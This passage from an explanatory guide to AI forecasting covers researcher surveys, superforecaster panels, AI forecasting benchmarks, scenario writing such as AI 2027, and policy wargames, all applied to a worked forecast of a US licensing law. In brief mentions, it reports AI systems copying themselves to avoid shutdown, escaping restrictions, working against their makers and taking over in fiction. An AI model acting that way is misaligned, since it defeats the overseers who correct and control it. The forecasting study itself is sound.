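### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the largest surveys of AI researchers. It invites people who have published in leading AI conferences and journals. They answer once, without seeing anyone else's answers. According to its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, 352 people took part in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

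AI Impacts asks some respondents for the years by which a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, and asks others for the chance that it will happen within fixed numbers of years. It fits a curve to each person's three answers and averages the curves. The headline date is the year when the averaged curve reaches 50%.

The main milestone is high-level machine intelligence, the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports that respondents to the 2023 survey forecast it for 2047, 13 years earlier than respondents did in 2022. The forecast had hardly changed between 2016, when it was 45 years away (about 2061), and 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

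The same survey puts the full automation of labour at 2116, 69 years after high-level machine intelligence and 48 years earlier than the 2022 survey did. The gap between the two milestones was also wide in the 2016 survey, where the median respondent put full automation 100 years away, more than twice as far off as high-level machine intelligence, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017). People apparently think of different obstacles when they picture an occupation, such as surgeon or lorry driver, than when they picture a list of tasks.

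Sarma and colleagues note that the framing of a question can move the forecast date by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. In AI Impacts' surveys, people asked how likely an event is by fixed years tend to give later dates than people asked when it will reach fixed probabilities.

A forecaster can learn more from how these dates change than from the dates themselves. The framing effect is about as large as the 13-year shift, but AI Impacts used the same wording in both surveys, so framing can't explain the shift. The mix of respondents might explain some of it, because the 2023 survey invited authors from six conferences and journals instead of two.

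Respondents to the 2024 survey, published in 2026, gave a median date of around 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem, on 20 November 2026. In the preceding months, AI systems, alone or with mathematicians, had solved dozens of less famous problems. A median that is 28 years too late could be bad luck, since half of all outcomes should come before the median, but most of forecasters' other errors about AI's abilities since 2023 have been in the same direction.

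### LEAP and its eighth wave

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its monthly LEAP survey to follow the same people over time. Its expert panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, and superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters qualified through a forecasting tournament funded by US intelligence in the early 2010s, and the rest through very accurate forecasts on a public website. Murphy and colleagues report that in the first three waves, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and the panels wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers.

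In Wave 8 (20 April to 11 May 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040. Panellists divided their probability among the levels of a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave level 8 a 35% chance, level 9 24% and level 10 11%.

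The average expected level among people who answered both times rose in every group:

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

This comparison follows the same 264 experts and superforecasters, so a change in who took part can't explain the rise, as it might in the AI Impacts surveys. The averages don't show how much individual forecasts moved in both directions. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one.

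In the same wave, the experts' median date for AGI was 2050, conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. On that condition, they gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave AGI the same 80% chance of arriving by 2100, with a median year of 2047.

Those dates seem to assume progress will slow sharply. Panellists also forecast when an AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time, on METR's measure. The institute told them the record in April was 1.5 hours. At the four-month doubling time Kokotajlo was using that month, the record would reach eight hours in early 2027. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert 2030. For the end of 2026, experts forecast 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos.

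### Opponents looking for a question that would move them

As a follow-up to its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023 to test whether much longer discussion would bring people closer to agreement. For eight weeks, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

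Two groups, one sceptical and one worried, forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said they did so because GPT-4's release had made policymakers and the public pay more attention to the risk, not because of their opponents' arguments.

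Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds as much as possible. A forecaster can't expect to move in a particular direction, because her current probability has to equal the average of her possible later ones, weighted by their likelihood. The institute gives the example of someone whose forecast is 25% and who thinks some other event has a 20% chance of happening. She would drop to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't, and 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 is 25. With a good crux, the two possible later forecasts are far apart for at least one side of a disagreement, so the outcome can bring the two sides closer.

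One of the best cruxes the institute found was whether METR or a similar group would report that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Most questions about near-term capabilities and economic effects were weaker cruxes.

The two groups agreed about much of the future, and both gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people in nearly all economically important work by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Many sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and events before 2030 can do little to test that. The exact numbers deserve little weight, because each side had only 11 people and the worried group was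 recruited largely through the project's funder and the effective altruism movement. Still, 22 well-informed people spent two months on the problem and hardly changed their minds, so an organiser shouldn't expect a short discussion to resolve such a deep disagreement. It would be more honest to publish both groups' forecasts than to average 0.12% and 20%.

### Whom to ask, including machines

The people who work closest to AI have recently made the best forecasts about the technology itself. Todd compared 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd suggests reading the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months. Company leaders also have reasons to exaggerate, and their record on AI progress isn't evidence that they can predict legislation.

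AI systems can now contribute forecasts alongside human experts. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with superforecasters on questions generated from data such as share prices and questions taken from prediction markets and similar sites. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from the startup Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41, so a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance 41% of the time if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. It was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

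But the institute had last polled superforecasters in 2024, on different questions, so it had to adjust statistically for difficulty. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, has an interest in doubting the result, but some of its objections are reasonable. In its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), one forecaster points out that if enough systems take the test, one will eventually pass by luck. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that some of the market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, need little more than a good database. It also says the systems may partly copy market prices.

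Metaculus avoids the problem of an old human baseline by having people and bots forecast the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points a question in the summer 2026 contest. The p-value was 0.935, so if the two teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 94% of the time. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. A point is roughly a 1% difference in the probability given to what happened, so the gap has shrunk from about 22% to almost nothing.

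Individual professionals still took the top four places. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the best ten, finishing 12 points behind the professionals. As with people, adding more bots doesn't help much if they are less accurate or make the same mistakes, and many bots probably run on the same few language models.

None of these contests tests forecasts over several years. Metaculus (2026) reports that all 297 questions in its spring contest resolved by May 2026. AI systems took first, second and fifth place in September's Metaculus Cup, but that competition lasts only four months, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI forecasting company Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an edge over several years. Nobody has been able to check this, because good AI forecasters are too new.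 AI forecasters also did markedly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

The low cost of AI forecasters is a good reason to use them anyway. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that an AI can do a week of his research in half an hour, though it is sometimes overconfident and misses connections. For the licensing question, an organiser could have several systems built on different models research the briefing and submit estimates alongside the human panel's.

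### When a developer can run the experiment

Panels are much less useful for predicting a single model's performance. In late 2025, LEAP's experts forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. Their median was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed on 20 December. The section had only 15 problems at the time, so the score meant five correct answers. Still, OpenAI could have run the test to learn the result, which the panel had to guess.

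Before training a model, the developer can run a scaling experiment to forecast the result. Suppose this forecast is typically off by 2 percentage points, about the average in Krajewski and colleagues' tests, and an expert panel's forecast is typically off by 10. If the errors are independent and neither forecast is biased, the best combination weights each forecast by one over its squared typical error. The panel then gets about 4% of the weight, and the typical error falls only from 2.00 points to 1.96. If the developer had only a rough trend that was also off by 10 points, the panel would get half the weight and the typical error would fall to about 7.

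A panel can still help forecast what small training runs can't show, such as whether Anthropic will end its pause, whether a rival's release will make it hurry, or whether a government will block the finished model.

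## Using scenarios and games when actors respond to one another

Curves and panels can help a forecaster estimate how good a company's next model will be and whether a government will block it. They help less in predicting what the company will do if it expects to be blocked. When each actor bases its decisions on what it expects the others to do, a small change in one actor's behaviour can reverse the others' choices.

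Suppose two laboratories, A and B, can each either hurry a new model to market or test it fully. B decides after seeing A's decision. If both test fully, each earns $5 billion. If only one hurries, it earns $8 billion and the other earns $1 billion. If both hurry, each earns $3 billion, but a regulator may suspend sales, which would cost each $4 billion.

Once A has hurried, B earns $1 billion if it tests fully and an average of $(3 − 4p) billion if it hurries, where p is the chance that the regulator would act. B therefore hurries only if p is below 50%. A does better by hurrying in every case.

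| Chance the regulator would act if both hurry | What the laboratories do | Chance of a suspension |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | Both hurry | 15% |
| 30% | Both hurry | 30% |
| 45% | Both hurry | 45% |
| 60% | Only A hurries | 0% |

The strictest regulator never suspends anyone, because its strictness deters B from rushing. A forecaster who had seen only the first three rows would have extended the trend and predicted 60%.

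Averages can mislead too. If half of a panel thinks p is 45% and half thinks it is 60%, the average is 52.5%, which implies no suspensions. Averaging the panel's final answers, 45% and 0%, gives about 22%. That is a fair probability, but it doesn't show that the answer depends entirely on how strict the regulator is.

This problem rarely arises in single-system prediction, because the questions on a benchmark stay the same whatever anyone expects. For multi-actor questions, forecasters can write scenarios that work out how the actors would respond, or have people play the actors in a game.

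### From uncertainties to stories

Scenario work usually has four steps:

1. List the uncertainties that could change the outcome most.
2. Combine their possible values, and discard combinations that make no sense.
3. Write each remaining future as a story, asking at every point what each actor would do next.
4. Pick out early signs that would show which story is coming true.

Planners use the term "morphological analysis" for this systematic listing and combining. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, used it between August 2024 and April 2025 to write AI scenarios for policymakers. The Centre started with 25 factors and kept nine that were important and reasonably independent of one another. It dropped job losses, for example, because they depend largely on what AI agents can do.

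The centre turned each factor into a yes-or-no question with a threshold. An international safety agreement counts only if at least 20 countries or regions join, including the US, the EU and China. Nine such questions have 2⁹, or 512, possible sets of answers. The centre describes four kinds that it discarded:

| Discarded combination | Reason |
|---|---|
| An escalating US–China AI race without automated AI research | Governments would not see AI as urgent enough |
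| One developer a year ahead of all others, a narrow US lead over China, and no international agreement | The answers contradict each other |
| Powerful models that anyone can download, but no large-scale misuse | Less relevant to policy |
| No automated AI research, and no reliable way to give AI its developer's goals | The goals of weaker AI matter less |

These four rules leave 210 combinations. The centre grouped them by similarity into about ten stories, then revised the stories with 20 outside experts. The arms race story originally ended in open conflict. Some experts thought a long stand-off was also plausible, so the final version has both endings.

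The centre gave its scenarios no probabilities, so the number of bad endings doesn't show how likely a bad ending is. It accepted that downloadable models might cause no great harm, but left that future out because policymakers would learn less from it. Discarding scenarios by rule can also exclude more than the writers intend. Under the centre's definitions, a US developer that trails China still counts as "less than 1 year ahead", so the second rule, read literally, also excludes a future in which a Chinese company is far ahead and there is no agreement.

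A good early sign is one that outsiders can observe and that differs between scenarios. The size of the largest training run is a poor sign because companies rarely publish it and it differs little between scenarios early on. It initially grows 2.5-fold a year in the centre's slowest scenarios and 3.5-fold in its fastest, so after two years the runs would differ only about twofold. Large state projects to win an AI race are much easier to see. Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing plans when AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or when it automates more than half of AI research.

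The UK's Government Office for Science also used morphological analysis for its AI scenarios for 2030, as the Centre for Future Generations notes. The office varied how capable and safe AI is, who controls it, how widely people use it and how well countries cooperate. The five scenarios range from "Unpredictable Advanced AI" to "AI Disappoints". After AI companies' rapid revenue growth in 2025 and 2026, "AI Disappoints" looks much less likely than when the office published it. In Canada, the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, held a full-day exercise with a think tank in spring 2025, according to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*.

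### How *AI 2027* came about

The best-known AI scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), follows a single path in much more detail. In it, a fictional US company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research. China steals the company's model in early 2027, which makes the race closer. By the end of the year AI surpasses people at every mental task, and there are signs that it is working against its makers. A committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending OpenBrain keeps racing, and the AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other it switches to a safer design, which works.

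Five people wrote *AI 2027* by starting from the present and repeatedly asking what would happen next. When they reached an ending, they threw the draft away and began again. According to *AI 2027*, they also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

*AI 2027* also used numerical forecasts, but some shaped its story more than others. Eli Lifland, one of the writers, explains in Filan (2026), *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that the forecast of computing power was made early and used directly in the text. The forecasts of when AI would automate coding and research came later and mostly served to explain dates already in the story, because moving the main events by a year would have meant a great deal of rewriting.

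A review in Inference Magazine said the scenario read like "a backwards rationalisation" of how runaway AI progress could happen. The scenario's writers say they weren't aiming for any particular ending, and their repeated restarts support that claim. But the reviewer has a point about the date.

### The most likely year and the median

The year 2027 was the writers' mode, the single most likely year, but not their median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with 45% left for later or never. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2030, and she gives an 82% chance that AGI will not arrive in 2027.

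When *AI 2027* came out, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Scott Alexander, another of the scenario's writers, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Many readers missed the difference between the scenario's timeline and the writers' median forecasts. Around the start of 2026, some newspapers compared the year the writers had earlier considered most likely with their new median dates, which exaggerated how far the forecasts had moved. Kokotajlo's median had moved about two and a half years, to December 2030.

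A path built from the most likely event at each step also leaves out surprises. Lifland tells Filan to imagine that something very strange has a 3% chance of happening each month. It is not the most likely event in any month, so it never enters the story. Yet over the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027, the chance that it happens at least once is 1 − 0.97³³, or 63%. Surprises can also delay AI more than they can speed it up, because a war over Taiwan's chip factories could delay it by many years, while a breakthrough can save only the time that remains. Lifland thinks the scenario should probably have included more strange events, although critics would then have attacked each one as unlikely.

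### The record so far

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario with events through 2025, and the group updated its assessment in August 2026. Todd adds revenue figures for September 2026.

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| $18 billion annualised revenue for the leading company in late 2025 | About $20 billion |
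| $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Leading US company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months |
| Leading Chinese company about 6 months behind | About 7 months |
| China begins to merge its companies' AI research in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |

The graders express real progress as a percentage of the story's pace. At 75%, something that takes nine months in the story takes 12 in reality. They estimated the pace at about 65% in February and 70 to 90% in August. The AI Futures Project projects that if progress continued at 75%, the AI that makes human programmers dispensable would arrive in mid-2027. METR's November report on faster progress at Anthropic came after this grading and would probably raise the estimated pace.

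The overall result depends on how the graders average the predictions. For 2025, averaging by category gave a pace of 58% to 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The graders preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. They were grading their own predictions, but they published a spreadsheet that others can check.

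This is a good record for such a specific forecast, but it mostly tests trend extrapolation. *AI 2027* says that its forecasts up to the end of 2026 relied heavily on extending straight lines. The scenario has done worse at predicting how actors respond. China's government had not taken over the country's AI research, as it does in the scenario, and no real company has a lead as comfortable as OpenBrain's. In the story, the big decision about whether to slow down comes in 2027, after an employee leaks a memo to the *New York Times*. In reality, several leading companies had backed a slowdown before the end of 2026, and Anthropic had reportedly paused training of its next model.

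### *What 2026 Looks Like*

Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. He graded it himself in an interview (Collier, 2026, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*).

He predicted that chatbots would learn to write notes to themselves before answering, and that developers would then combine them into teams of agents. He also predicted training runs costing over $100 million and US restrictions on chip sales to China, though he expected the restrictions in 2024 and they came in 2022. He thought hundreds of millions of people would talk to chatbots regularly by 2026, and more than a billion now do.

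Chip factories took longer to build than he expected, and he was wrong that the chip shortage would ease in 2024. His largest error was predicting that AI propaganda would flood the internet until American liberals and conservatives used entirely separate technology. He now suspects that technology companies found it less attractive to take sides. But he told Collier that the effect of AI propaganda could be as large as he predicted or close to nothing, because nobody outside the platforms can measure it. The prediction had no resolution criteria, so even he can't determine whether it was right.

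As with *AI 2027*, he predicted the technology better than he predicted how people would respond to it. The essay is also famous partly because its predictions did well, so anyone using it to judge scenarios in general would need to know how many others from 2021 failed and were forgotten.

### Games with human players

A scenario writer has to invent every actor's response, so she may make China's leaders behave just as she expects. In a game, other people make those choices and can surprise her.

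The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, runs a four-hour game for 8 to 14 people, according to its *About Us* page. The game starts in April 2027 of the scenario, when a US company has built an AI that outperforms the best programmers and China has stolen it. The project chose that moment because its members consider it the last one they can predict with any confidence. No two of the more than 30 runs went the same way. All included cyberattacks, and most ended with superintelligence. Some included an invasion of Taiwan, and a few led to a world war.

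RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises start with a crisis and last two hours. Girven, who works on them, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players a run. Officials, researchers and people from industry play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on security. Someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) explain in *Infinite Potential* that each crisis is also meant to be a step toward a world transformed by AI.

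*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) covers four runs of a game in which rogue AI agents launch a worldwide cyberattack. Another report in the series (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten runs with 119 participants, in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic. In both games, the players work out what the crisis means for national security, discuss possible responses and recommend one to the president.

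Players' advice can depend on how they define AGI and how far ahead they think their country is. Someone who pictures a very good office assistant will recommend different measures from someone who pictures a system that can design weapons unaided. A two-year lead over China leaves time for testing and negotiation, but a two-month lead may not. An organiser should therefore state the definition and the lead, then run the same crisis again with different definitions and leads. If players recommend the same response with either lead, a government has less need to know the exact lead before it prepares.

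Organisers shouldn't treat the results as probabilities. If all four cyberattack games had produced the same recommendation, Laplace's rule would give an 83% chance that a fifth would too. But that only forecasts what another group of players would recommend, and players don't answer to voters or put lives at risk. Girven describes the aim as preparedness rather than prediction.

### Why detail makes a story less likely

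If a scenario has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening given the steps before it, the whole scenario has about a 35% chance of happening (0.9¹⁰). With 20 steps, the chance falls to about 12%. Yet people often find a scenario more believable when it has more detail.

In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference. They asked one group how likely the US and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would break off relations. The second event can't be more likely, since it includes the first. But the typical estimate was 0.47% for the second and 0.14% for the first, because the invasion supplied a reason for the break.

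Kokotajlo accepts that adding detail makes a story less likely. How much this lowers the chance of the ending depends on which details the ending requires. Lifland remembers giving the specific goals of the AI in *AI 2027* only a 10 to 20% chance, but the writers think many other goals would lead to the same ending. If a story has ten independent steps that are each 90% likely, the full story has about a 35% chance, but an outcome that requires only three of those steps has about a 73% chance. Readers should therefore identify the steps the ending requires, such as AI taking over most AI research, and judge how likely those are.

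Defenders of scenarios reply that scenarios are meant to help people prepare. Sarma and colleagues point out that military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Writing a story also raises questions the writer hadn't considered. Kokotajlo began to wonder how chatbots would come to talk about their own feelings only when his 2021 story reached that point. Someone writing a story in which Congress passes a licensing law would soon have to decide when the law's ban on unlicensed activity takes effect.

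Failing to write a plausible scenario can be just as informative. AI Futures Project tried to write a hopeful ending to *AI 2027* in which making AI safe takes much longer than a few months, but couldn't find a believable way for governments and companies to wait that long. The group's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends testing policy proposals the same way, by trying to describe a plausible world in which they help. Many proposals show problems when someone tries this. In July 2026, the group published its own proposals as a scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*.

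These benefits don't depend on the story coming true, but a story presented as a forecast can still be criticised for being inaccurate. *AI 2027* states that its goal is predictive accuracy, so critics can fairly judge its dates and probabilities. Preparation can also do harm, since a story about an AI race with China, like other published forecasts, can help cause what it predicts.

A government that can't afford to prepare for every scenario needs to estimate how likely each one is. Suppose a ministry has money for one of two programmes that cost the same. One would prevent $200 billion of damage if an AI-designed virus were released, and the other would prevent $20 billion of harm if many people suddenly lost their jobs. The virus scenario is more gripping, but if it has a 1% chance of happening and the job losses have a 20% chance, the virus programme prevents an average of $2 billion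 of harm and the jobs programme prevents $4 billion.

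## Combining the methods into one forecast

A forecaster can turn scenarios into a single probability by dividing the future into a few branches that don't overlap. She estimates how likely each branch is and how likely the outcome would be in it, then adds up the results:

P(A) = Σ P(A|s) × P(s)

A is the outcome, s is a branch, and P(A|s) is the chance of A if that branch comes true. The branches have to cover every possibility, so their probabilities add up to 100%.

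Each number can come from the method that suits it best. For the licensing law, an expert survey gives the chance of a serious AI incident, polls help predict the next presidential election, and base rates show how often Congress passes such laws.

### Finishing the licensing forecast

The base rates for the licensing law gave a starting estimate of 15%. Two events could change that estimate a lot by the end of 2030. One is an AI incident that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, which has about a 15% chance, judging from the LEAP experts' figures. The other is the inauguration in January 2029 of a president who has promised to sign a licensing law.

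The second event doesn't depend only on which party wins. Hashim and colleagues mention a poll in which voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown, and an article by a Republican congressman urging his party to offer safeguards. The numbers below are illustrative:

| Branch | Chance of branch | Chance of a law in that branch | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incident and a president in favour | 8% | 60% | 4.8% |
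| Serious incident, no president in favour | 7% | 30% | 2.1% |
| President in favour, no serious incident | 42% | 25% | 10.5% |
| Neither | 43% | 6% | 2.6% |
| Total | 100% | | 20% |

An incident doesn't make a law certain, partly because the incident could come too late. Smaller incidents have had little effect so far. In July 2026, news broke that an OpenAI model had escaped its restrictions, and two members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act the same week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026). Congress hadn't passed the bill by December.

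The 25% chance of a law under a president in favour is low because that president would have less than two years to sign one and bring it into force. If neither event happens, a law is unlikely but possible. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that some Republicans now support restrictions, and that one advocate of mandatory audits sees "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress.

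The administration's own actions could also lead to a law. OpenAI limited public access to GPT-5.6 after discussions with officials, according to a letter from five Democratic senators in MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. The senators called the government's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and asked for rules to be written into law.

The branch with a president in favour and no incident supplies just over half of the total, and a wrong estimate there would change the total most. Raising the chance of a law in that branch from 15% to 40% would raise the total from 16% to 26%. Similarly wide ranges for the other branches change the total by less than five points each.

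The final forecast is therefore about 20%, five points above the base rate. The new Democratic majorities and public worry about AI are good reasons for the increase. The forecaster shouldn't average the 15% and the 20%, because she already used the 15% to help choose the branch estimates. If the branches had added up to 50%, she would have needed much better reasons to depart so far from the base rate.

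### Outcomes with a shared cause

Many AI forecasts depend on how fast the technology improves, so they tend to be right or wrong together. Suppose a forecaster gives each of four events a 30% chance by 2030: AI companies' revenue passes $1 trillion a year, AI assists a quarter of US work hours, data centres double their share of US electricity use, and unemployment among new graduates doubles. If the events were independent, the chance of all four would be 0.3⁴, or 0.8%.

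Now suppose there is a 25% chance of fast AI progress. Each event has a 75% chance if progress is fast and a 15% chance if it isn't. Each still has a 30% chance overall, since 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.15 is 0.30, but the chances of the combinations are very different:

| Number of events that happen | If independent | With a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 39% |
| 1 | 41% | 29% |
| 2 | 26% | 13% |
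| 3 | 8% | 11% |
| 4 | 1% | 8% |

The average number of events is 1.2 in both columns. But with the shared cause, all four events are about ten times as likely to happen together, and it is also much more likely that none of them happens. A government that multiplied the four probabilities would prepare too little for both extremes.

The forecast for the licensing law is less sensitive. Fast progress might make both an incident and a president who favours the law more likely. If the chance of both were 10% instead of 8%, with each event's overall chance unchanged, the forecast would rise only from 20.0% to 20.2%.

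Shared causes also affect how people should judge past errors. Astral Codex Ten reports that some experts would treat the many underestimates of AI progress between 2022 and 2026 as "one big correlated failure". On that view, a forecaster who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, coding and revenue may have made one mistake about the pace of AI, not three.

### Choosing which questions to watch

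Once the branches are in place, a forecaster wants to know which early events would be most informative about the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute developed conditional trees for this purpose. A conditional tree starts with a long-range question and adds nearer-term events that would change the answer's probability, each with a yes branch and a no branch.

McCaslin and colleagues tested the method on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They held hour-long interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters, following these steps:

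1. The interviewee estimates the chance of extinction.
2. She suggests events that have at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, often 2030, and would raise her estimate a lot.
3. She picks the best one and estimates the chance of extinction if it happens.
4. She repeats this for later dates, assuming that the earlier events have happened.

The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 questions with resolution criteria. To rank the questions, they measured how much each answer would be expected to change a forecaster's mind. If her current probability is q and an answer would change it to p, the size of the change is:

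D = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The value of a question is the average of D over its possible answers, weighted by how likely each answer is. The largest possible value is −q × ln q − (1 − q) × ln(1 − q). Dividing the question's value by this maximum gives the share of her uncertainty that the answer is expected to remove.

For example, suppose a committee has a 40% chance of approving a licensing bill by the end of 2027. If it does, the chance of a law rises from 20% to 32%, and if it doesn't, the chance falls to 12%. D is 0.040 for a yes and 0.023 for a no, so the average is 0.030. The largest possible value is 0.500, which means the committee vote removes about 6% of the uncertainty. Here are some other candidates, again with illustrative numbers:

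| Event | Chance | Law if yes | Law if no | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either chamber passes a licensing bill by the end of 2028 | 20% | 52% | 12% | 14% |
| A president in favour takes office in 2029 | 50% | 31% | 9% | 7% |
| A serious incident by the end of 2030 | 15% | 46% | 15% | 6% |
| A committee approves a licensing bill by the end of 2027 | 40% | 32% | 12% | 6% |
| A committee holds a hearing in 2027 | 95% | 20.5% | 10.5% | 0.3% |

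An incident would change the forecast more than the election of a president in favour would, but it is less likely, so the election is slightly more informative on average. The hearing would add almost no information because everyone expects it. The committee vote has the advantage of coming first.

In the extinction study, eight superforecasters rated the best new questions and some of the most popular AI questions from two forecasting sites. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). The most informative question overall was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffectual. It removed 6.3% of the uncertainty, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question.

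Those results come from very few people, so one strong opinion could lift a question to the top. The ratings also measure only how people expect to change their minds, and nobody can check those expectations until the questions resolve. The method takes a lot of work, so someone forecasting a single bill would do better to write five or six candidate questions herself.

Two parts of the study are useful even for a small project. The survey software checked whether answers were consistent. For example, a forecaster might think that a president in favour is 50% likely, and that the law would have a 50% chance under that president. The law's overall chance must then be at least 25%, so a forecast of 20% would be inconsistent. McCaslin and colleagues also asked for forecasts under all 16 combinations of answers to four questions, which showed whether the questions overlapped. For the licensing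 law, the committee vote and the chamber vote would overlap a lot, because learning that a committee approved a bill adds almost nothing once the House has passed it.

### When a law follows the danger

Officials usually want to know how their own decisions would change the odds, so Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters ask conditional questions. But an ordinary conditional forecast can be badly misleading about a policy's effects.

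The link between two events in a conditional tree doesn't have to be causal. In the branch table for the licensing law, the chance of a serious incident is 35% in futures with a law and 10% in futures without one. The chances differ because incidents make Congress more likely to act, not because the law causes incidents.

The same thing can happen when the harm comes after the law. Suppose nobody yet knows how dangerous AI will be in the early 2030s, but Congress will respond to early signs. A licensing law would halve the risk of a disaster whatever the level of danger:

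| Danger | Chance | Chance that Congress passes a law | Disaster without a law | Disaster with a law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30% | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Low | 70% | 10% | 4% | 2% |

An accurate conditional forecast gives a 14% chance of disaster if Congress passes the law and 11% if it doesn't. The chance is higher with the law because danger is high in 68% of the futures where it passes, but in only 19% of the futures where it doesn't. Someone could easily misread the forecast as showing that the law makes disasters more likely.

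A causal forecast estimates what would happen if somebody imposed the law regardless of the danger. Statisticians write this as P(Y|do(X)), where Y is the disaster and X is the law. If z is the level of danger and no other shared cause is at work, then:
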